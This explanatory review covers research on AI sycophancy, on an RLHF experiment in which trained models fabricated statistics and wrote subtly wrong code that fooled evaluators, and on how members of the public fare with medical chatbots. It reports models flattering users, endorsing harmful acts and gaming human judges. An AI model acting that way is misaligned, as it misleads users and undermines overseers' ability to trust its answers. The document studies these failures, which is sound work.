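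Besides noting the missing test, OpenAI wrote that "our evals won't catch everything" and that it expected real use to reveal subtle or emerging problems, such as changes in tone, before its tests did. Events after GPT-5's release partly support this. The GPT-5 system card had listed emotional dependency as an area that still needed reliable tests. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test of emotional reliance and described work with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI says this work reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%.

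OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that, on test conversations in which the user showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model gave acceptable responses only 25% of the time, compared with 94% for the October version. On emotional reliance, the figures were 69% and 99%. The model OpenAI shipped in August therefore did much better on sycophancy but still handled a related problem badly. The contrast between the two versions overstates the change, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and the results don't represent ordinary conversations.

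Even with a test in place, results before release and results in use can lead to different conclusions. In the table below, offline scores are the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policy. The figures come from the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for its August update.

| New model and test | Offline score, old to new | Result with real users |
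|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, emotional reliance | 0.812 to 0.785 | Improvement, with high statistical confidence |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, emotional reliance | 0.995 to 0.963 (not significant) | No increase in bad responses observed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, self-harm | 0.967 to 0.901 (significant) | No increase in bad responses observed |

OpenAI says it is investigating the disagreements in the last two cases, which need not mean that either measurement is wrong. The offline tests use difficult, adversarial conversations, whereas A/B tests sample ordinary ones, in which bad responses of this kind are very rare. If a model gives a bad response in one in 10,000 conversations and a new version doubles that rate, then in a test with 100,000 conversations for each version, the old model would give about 10 bad responses and the new one about 20. The standard error of that difference is about 5.5, so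 a test of this size would often miss the doubling. The GPT-4o update's sycophancy, by contrast, was common enough to become clear within days, and a small test that measured sycophancy could have found it.

The missing test explains most of what went wrong with the April update. OpenAI's warning matters more for problems that nobody has named, since a developer can't write a test for those. Hands-on testing is the only check in OpenAI's process that can catch them before release, which is a reason to take testers' vague unease seriously. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI similarly cautioned that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

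Outsiders can no longer follow OpenAI's sycophancy score from release to release. The system cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 Instant and the August update of GPT-5.6 report emotional reliance but have no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally. The emotional reliance score is no substitute, because it counts policy violations, and a model can praise a mediocre essay without breaking policy.

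The rollback also left users with a fairly sycophantic model. GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026). By then the model was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusional behaviour.

### Sycophancy in other models

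Researchers have measured sycophancy in many other models, but their figures vary widely because they count different things. The oldest kind of test checks whether a model gives in on a question of fact. SycEval, by Fanous and colleagues (2025), put medical and mathematical questions to three leading models and then disputed their answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that SycEval found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases and a change from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. The lower figure is the better measure of harm, because the higher one includes cases where a model gave up a wrong answer for a right one, which is what most users would want.

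A model may also agree with a user's false belief before anyone disputes its answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), the user stated an incorrect opinion without supporting it, and the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. The rate was almost the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

SYCON Bench, by Hong and colleagues (2025), measures how soon a model changes its position under sustained pressure in a longer conversation, and how often it shifts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes the results for 17 models as showing that alignment tuning made sycophancy worse, while larger size and training in reasoning made models more resistant. This fits OpenAI's explanation of its update, but it doesn't settle whether sycophancy begins with human feedback. Perez and colleagues had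 found sycophancy in models before any such training, but a later attempt to repeat that result on OpenAI's base models failed.

Tests of factual agreement don't cover most of what GPT-4o's users complained about. Someone who asks whether they were right to skip a friend's wedding, for example, isn't making a claim that can be looked up. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) use the term "social sycophancy" for approval of a person's actions or self-image. They tested 11 models on three sets of prompts and used a language model to count how often the responses explicitly endorsed the user's actions.

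On 3,027 general requests for advice, the human responses endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 47% more often. The researchers appear to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 86%. On 6,560 statements describing harmful or irresponsible acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that the writer behaved badly in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

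The researchers kept only posts with that verdict in the third set, which fixed the human rate there at zero. Any disagreement with it therefore counts as sycophancy, even an honest difference of opinion. The human responses in the first set came from popular Reddit comments and advice columnists, and the researchers note that these probably reflect American norms.

A related benchmark, ELEPHANT, avoids the first problem by presenting both sides of the same moral conflict. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy*, the models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases. No single view of the conflict can justify approving of both people. In September 2026, a journalist tried something similar in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*. When she claimed that social media had made people happier, ChatGPT partly agreed, and when she claimed the opposite in a new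 conversation, it replied "Broadly, yes". She tried each claim only once, so the test illustrates the method but is little evidence of how often this happens.

All these tests use prompts that researchers chose. Anthropic instead sampled a million conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026. It kept one per user, which left about 639,000, and picked out those in which people sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier then checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. According to the results quoted by Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

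These rates are lower than those in most of the experiments, partly because ordinary requests give a model fewer chances to be sycophantic than prompts written to provoke it. They also depend on a classifier that the company built. The variation between subjects is still useful, because a developer looking only at the average would miss the subjects where sycophancy is concentrated. Anthropic then trained its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, on data about personal guidance. Its rate of sycophancy on relationships was half that of Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects.

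### Effects on users

Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments, with 1,604 participants in all, to find out how sycophancy affects people and how they rate it.

In the first study, 804 people read about a conflict in which the Reddit community had judged one person to be in the wrong. They imagined being that person and read a response that either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the community. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot to be either non-sycophantic or sycophantic at a rate similar to commercial models.

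On a seven-point scale, people who had read the sycophantic response rated the behaviour about two points more right and were about one and a half points less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, at about one point for being right and half a point for making amends. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

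The version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the effect was no weaker when the response had a neutral, machine-like tone or participants were told that an AI had written it. Lee said in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* that what matters is what the AI tells people about their actions. OpenAI's testers had worried about GPT-4o's tone, but on this evidence, changing the tone alone would not have removed the harm.

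Random assignment makes it likely that the sycophantic responses caused these differences. But the researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation, so it is unclear how many participants later apologised or how long the effect lasted. In the second experiment, nobody else judged the participants' conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

Other experiments had similar results. *A Rational Analysis* describes a study where people became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes after talking to an agreeable model, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. *SWAY* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic models made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. *A Rational Analysis* treats this as a sampling problem. If a model mainly supplies examples that fit what users already think, users who take them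 as ordinary evidence become more certain without learning anything new.

There is less evidence on severe harm. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Moore and colleagues (2026) found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. Logs from harmed users alone can't show whether the sycophancy caused the harm, because unharmed users may have received just as much of it.

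People's preference for the sycophantic model is the most important of these findings for a company that trains and tests on user feedback. A 9% higher quality rating would count in the model's favour in an A/B test. OpenAI's first plan after the rollback was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which may help if people come to regret advice they liked at first. But Cheng and colleagues' participants also wanted to return to the sycophantic model, so a company that measures satisfaction by how often people return could reward the same behaviour again. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations. In the rare cases where the model undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, they at first rated the conversations positively.

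## An experiment in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing

People who rated GPT-4o's flattery highly were mostly judging advice, which rarely has a single correct answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used questions with known correct answers, so they could measure how often people approved wrong answers before and after training. People approved wrong answers more often after training, while the model's accuracy hardly changed. Other researchers have since found serious faults in the training, which weaken the result as evidence about RLHF in general but have less effect on what it shows about human evaluators.

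### Two tasks and little time

The first task was reading comprehension on QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues kept two answer options per question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an option and wrote an argument for it. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming puzzles with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

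Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters (Llama 2 for reading, DeepSeek Coder for programming). After training them on examples, the researchers used PPO to raise a reward that stood in for human judgement. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about arguments of this kind and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the puzzle's two easiest tests. Passing those tests correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

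The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read in full. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and no evaluator knew which version of the model had written an answer.

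| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

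The last column is the false-positive rate, which the researchers computed on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Random guessing gives an error rate of 50%, so evaluators on the reading task were only slightly better than chance even before RLHF.

### Where the extra approval came from

An approved answer is either right or wrong. Call the share of all answers that are right and approved R, the share that are wrong and approved W, and the share that are right but rejected M. Then approval is R + W, accuracy is R + M, and the evaluators' error rate is W + M. Solving for W gives:

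W = (approval − accuracy + error rate) / 2

With the Arena reward, Wen and colleagues report that approval rose by 9.4 points, accuracy fell by 1.8 and the evaluators' error rate rose by 7.4. The share of answers that were wrong but approved therefore rose by (9.4 + 1.8 + 7.4)/2 = 9.3 points, while the share that were right and approved rose by only 0.1. Almost all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. A developer who looked only at approval would have missed the fall in accuracy.

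The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors. A few easily misled evaluators don't explain it either, because the error rate rose for 71 to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward instead, accuracy improved and the false-positive rate rose much less.

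### How training selects persuasive errors

If a polished wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one, the policy can raise its reward by polishing its answers without making them correct. Training removes the errors that the judge would notice, because they lower the reward, and leaves the ones the judge would miss. The remaining wrong answers are harder to catch, even if there are no more of them than before. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

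One reading question asked what redirecting funds would do for open-access journals. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers would gain funds. The untrained version gave a vague argument about saved costs. The trained version invented quotations with figures for gains to the British and American economies. An evaluator agreed with it because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

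In one programming puzzle, people queue for a cinema ticket that costs 25 roubles, each holding a note of 25, 50 or 100, and the program must decide whether the clerk can give everyone change. The untrained model's program looked up the notes of the two people ahead without checking that there were two, and evaluators spotted the fault in the code. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious flaw and passed all five tests that an evaluator wrote. On another puzzle, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's. Yet it passed every test the evaluator tried, and its tangled loops made it harder to read than the untrained model's program.

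### Errors in a confident tone

Tone alone can hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer hesitantly or assertively. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample.

| Tone | Answers in which crowdworkers found factual errors | Answers in which the researchers found them |
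|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' order was the reverse of the researchers': they found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be due to chance, and hesitant answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive answers is far too large to be due to chance.

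Factual errors also had little influence on the overall quality scores from a separate group of workers, while refusing to answer lowered those scores most. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality scores, so training on such scores could make a model more assertive. Llama 2, the only model in the study known to have had full RLHF, did sound more assertive than others with the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways. Arena's style control would not remove the effect of assertiveness.

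### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on Wen and colleagues' experiment and found two faults in the reading task. First, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the policy. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and classified 86 to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable. Second, the reward models received only the question, the options and the argument, without the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could not have measured whether it did. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

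They then repeated the Arena version with full passages, the newer model Llama 3.1 and a prompt that asked for reasons before the answer. Reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy went from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that developers with little computing power often shorten texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. This fairly describes some real evaluations, but their paper presented the set-up as standard RLHF. A table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the text never discusses the omission. The reading result therefore supports the narrower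 claim that RLHF makes a model more misleading when the reward can't reflect whether an answer is right.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. Their retrained model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. They examined the data and the starting model for the programming task but did not repeat the reinforcement learning. The original code had cut about 30% of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the sounder of the two, although it rests on ten evaluators and a reward that was a fixed rule, not a model of human preferences.

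The evaluators' mistakes were real even though the training had faults. The evaluators had the full passage and still approved about 70% of the wrong answers on which the researchers compared the two versions. Time probably mattered a great deal, because the answer key came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time or the evaluators' skill, so it is unknown how quickly the problem shrinks as either increases.

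Newer models make fewer mistakes on this task. GPT-4o answered 92 to 95% of the questions correctly when it had the whole passage. But a lower error rate doesn't make each mistake easier to find. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and hurried evaluators approve 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. About 4% of the approved answers will be wrong, compared with 5% of all answers, and the evaluators will have rejected a tenth of the right ones.

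### Giving evaluators help

More evaluators can help if each is right more often than not. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. But when an answer misleads most evaluators, a majority vote is wrong more often than an individual. If each person independently has a 70% chance of approving a wrong answer, a majority of five will approve it 84% of the time.

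DeepMind also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. People were right 71.3% of the time on those sentences, so using their majority verdicts there and the AI's elsewhere raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave workers different parts of the fact-checker's output for the difficult sentences. Search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but workers did significantly worse than they had without help where it was wrong, and the overall gain disappeared. With quotations alone, the combined system reached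 91.3% accuracy.

When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the full output with the AI's verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy. Unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably through practice, although weaker workers may also have dropped out.

Search tools can also strengthen a wrong belief. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people read GPT-4's answers and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The outcome may have differed from DeepMind's because these people already knew the model's answer, whereas DeepMind's workers had seen evidence without the fact-checker's verdict. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two best candidate answers to 122 questions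 on which the model was unsure. This helped them when the model's first choice was right but gave no meaningful gain when that choice was wrong.

Hearing both sides may help. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, with 192 participants, arguments for both answers improved accuracy where the model was wrong but brought no overall advantage. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AI systems had argued opposite sides than after hearing one AI adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which compared a single adviser with debates and group discussion, is also favourable to debate for human judges. DeepMind's workers, however, did no better with a one-round debate than with no help. A single adviser may argue for the wrong side, so it is easier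 for debate to improve on a single adviser than on no help at all.

A developer can test whether evaluators are able to check a given kind of answer by mixing in answers already known to be right or wrong. If evaluators approve a share t of the right ones and a share f of the wrong ones, then a model with accuracy p will have an approval rate of:

approval = t × p + f × (1 − p)

When people approve right answers (t) and wrong answers (f) at the same rate, approval carries no information about accuracy, however many people vote. The developer also has to measure f again after each round of training. Suppose t is 80%, f is 40% and the model is right half the time, which gives 60% approval. If training raises f to 60% and changes nothing else, approval rises to 70%. A developer still using the old f would conclude that accuracy had risen from 50% to 75%.

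## Medical advice: model scores compared with what members of the public achieve

The evaluators in those experiments only had to judge answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad headache also has to describe the symptoms, pick out the useful part of the reply and decide what to do next. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll from that year in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

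Models reach the pass mark on questions from medical licensing exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also help members of the public, in a study of 1,298 adults in Britain. When the researchers gave medical scenarios directly to three models, they nearly always named a relevant condition. People who used the same models named one in only about a third of cases, less often than people who looked things up in their usual way.

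### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses that begin at home, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Each scenario addressed the reader as the patient and included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered. The doctors revised the texts until all three agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key.

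The researchers recruited participants online between August and October 2024, paid them £2.25 each, and made each group resemble the British adult population. They randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and each group supplied 600 responses.

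Participants were asked which of five services they needed: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They were also asked to name all the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. The researchers counted this second answer as correct if it included at least one condition from the answer key.

| Outcome | Models alone | People using a model | Control group |
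|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | about 47% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

The control figures in the table are estimates from other numbers in the paper. People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that model users had (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), so their advantage is unlikely to be chance. Across all four groups, people chose the right level of care 43.0% of the time, and the control group did not differ significantly from any model's users. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

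The scoring probably somewhat exaggerates the gap between models and people in naming conditions. It did not penalise wrong conditions, so a longer list was more likely to include a correct one, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. This matters less when comparing the control group with the people using models, since people answered the same question in both groups.

The models' own answers were much less accurate on the level of care. GPT-4o was right 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%. Llama 3 did not do significantly better than the people who used it.

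### Where the information was lost

The researchers also looked for the conditions each model mentioned in its conversations with participants. The table shows how often at least one of these conditions was relevant.

| Model | Given the whole scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Command R+ did worst of the three models when tested alone and best in conversation with users, though the conversation figures have margins of error of about six points. Even so, its users named the fewest relevant conditions of any group. A developer comparing the models' scores when tested alone would have learned little about which one would help people most.

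On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, and in 69% when they relied on what a participant told them. Participants included a relevant condition in their own answers in about 34% of cases. The second drop, about 35 percentage points, was larger than the first, about 26.

To find out how this happened, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the user's opening message left out information the model needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could cause the symptoms, which limited what the model could usefully reply. One seemed to withhold a fact on purpose to check the model's suggestions against it.

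The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling a partial American phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number.

According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), two people described the haemorrhage in nearly the same words and received opposite advice. Both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but one wrote of the "worst headache ever" and the other of a "terrible" headache. The model told the first to go to hospital and the second to lie down in a dark room. Doctors do treat the worst headache of someone's life as a warning sign, but a doctor who heard the milder version together with a stiff neck would have asked how bad the headache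 was and how suddenly it came on.

Users then had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions users gave in their answers, 38.7% were right, so they did little better than they would have by picking from the suggestions at random. When asked to explain their choices, some users treated the model like a person, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study had likewise overlooked errors in assertive answers.

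Doctors deal with incomplete accounts by taking a history, which means asking about symptoms that patients don't know are important. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study of 80 new outpatients in which the doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter and history matched the one finally accepted in 66 cases. A test that supplies a full description of the case leaves out history-taking.

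### Exam questions and simulated patients

Trials with people are slow, so developers usually test models on exam questions or in conversations with simulated patients. Bean and colleagues checked whether either method would have predicted their results with human participants. They added these experiments after registering their plan for the main study.

The researchers took 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios from MedQA, the most widely used collection of licensing-exam questions. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's score on the matching questions with the success rate of people who had used that model on that scenario. The model's exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing the level of care. Exam scores and users' success rates were also largely uncorrelated. In several cases, the model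 scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

A model's good score on gallstone questions therefore did not mean that people given a scenario with gallstone symptoms would do well with its help. Three models are too few to show whether a model with a higher exam score helps people more than one with a lower score. Some of the exam scores were also rough, since only six questions matched the tinnitus scenario, so each one moved the score by 17 points.

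The researchers simulated patients by giving GPT-4o a scenario and telling it to play a patient without medical knowledge. It consulted each of the three models ten times about each scenario, then answered the same two questions as the participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both much more often than people did. They chose the right level of care as often as the models did alone, so the simulation did not reproduce the drop in accuracy on that question seen when people used the models.

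The simulated patients' answers were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one, whereas people who read the same scenario disagreed with one another.

A simulation that was too optimistic could still be useful if it identified the scenarios that people found hard. To test this, the researchers fitted a line for each model across the ten scenarios:

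human accuracy = a + b × simulated accuracy

If the slope b were 1, people would score ten points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher. For the level of care, b was 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. For naming conditions, it was between −0.17 and −0.01 across the three models, so simulated scores did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. The margins of error on these slopes are wide because there were only ten scenarios, but all six exclude 1.

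A likely reason is that GPT-4o, which played the patient, had the scenario and could name a relevant condition by itself in almost every case. An instruction to behave like a layperson may therefore not have stopped it from mentioning the symptoms that mattered. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites similar findings by other researchers that simulated participants answered questions more accurately than people and that simulated users were too cooperative. It also cites a contrary result by Kirk and colleagues, who found similar slopes for participants and their simulated twins, so simulation may work better for some purposes than for others.

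Newer simulations are designed to make patients more difficult. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) keeps the clinical facts of a case the same and varies the patient's trust, patience and willingness to volunteer information. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians checked 32 simulated consultations and found the patients' replies plausible and consistent with their assigned characters. This is useful evidence of realism, but simulated patients who sound real may still make different decisions from real people. Checking this requires results from real people on the same cases, and Bean and colleagues discovered the faults in their own simulation by making that comparison.

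### The same model as a clinician's assistant

GPT-4o did better in Kenya, where it checked the work of clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built into its patient records. Penda's clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, handle most visits. The officer makes every decision, but as they fill in a patient's record, the tool sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns a green signal for no concern, a yellow one for advice the officer may open, or a red one that opens a warning the officer must acknowledge.

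In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's other figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

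These gains depended partly on how Penda deployed the tool. During the first month, the reductions were only 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and both could have been due to chance. Clinicians left red warnings unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who were not shown the warnings. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and told them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the group without the tool. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, so its benchmark score could not have predicted the improvement.

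The doctors rated notes rather than patients' health. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement may have been in the record-keeping. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% by the doctors' ratings and 21.5% by GPT-4.1's. Korom and colleagues suggest that the ratings may differ because a language model had already assessed the notes while the clinicians were writing them.

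Follow-up calls showed no clear benefit to patients. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients' behaviour was also a poor indicator of the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

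A later trial of the same tool measured patients' health as its main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool still used GPT-4o. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups of clinicians had seen different numbers of patients at each clinic. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher), so the trial did not establish a benefit. Because failures were rare, a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit.

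The notes did improve again, with reviewers more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) put this result in its headline. A reader who saw only these ratings would have expected patients to benefit more than the trial found.

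Clinicians also ignored good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that came with red warnings and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72% of cases.

### Newer systems and people's own symptoms

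The most common objection to Bean and colleagues' study is that it tested outdated models. In CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson cited the company's internal data and said that current models answer health questions much better than the one in the study. One of the researchers, a general practitioner, replied in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

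The evidence from newer systems is mixed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health advised people to be seen within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. In borderline cases, the advice was much more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care, when relatives or friends were mentioned as playing down the symptoms.

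Systems that ask more questions seem to do better. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a medical chatbot. Versions that interviewed people about their symptoms before offering a diagnosis were substantially more accurate than those that let the user lead the conversation. A panel of clinicians assessed 517 cases where a clinician had already diagnosed the user, and the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses was more accurate than lists from clinicians who read the same conversation. Those clinicians couldn't ask questions, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot would outperform them in a consultation.

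This is good evidence that a system can recover much of the information people leave out at first. But the study scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not what users understood or decided. In Bean and colleagues' study, most of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people in the United States asked two chatbots about their own health. An ordinary chatbot asked no question in 90% of its first replies, while one designed to seek context nearly always asked something. People rated the context-seeking chatbot more helpful and better tailored to them, though they had no clear preference for using it again. The research on sycophancy shows that satisfaction is weak evidence of better decisions.

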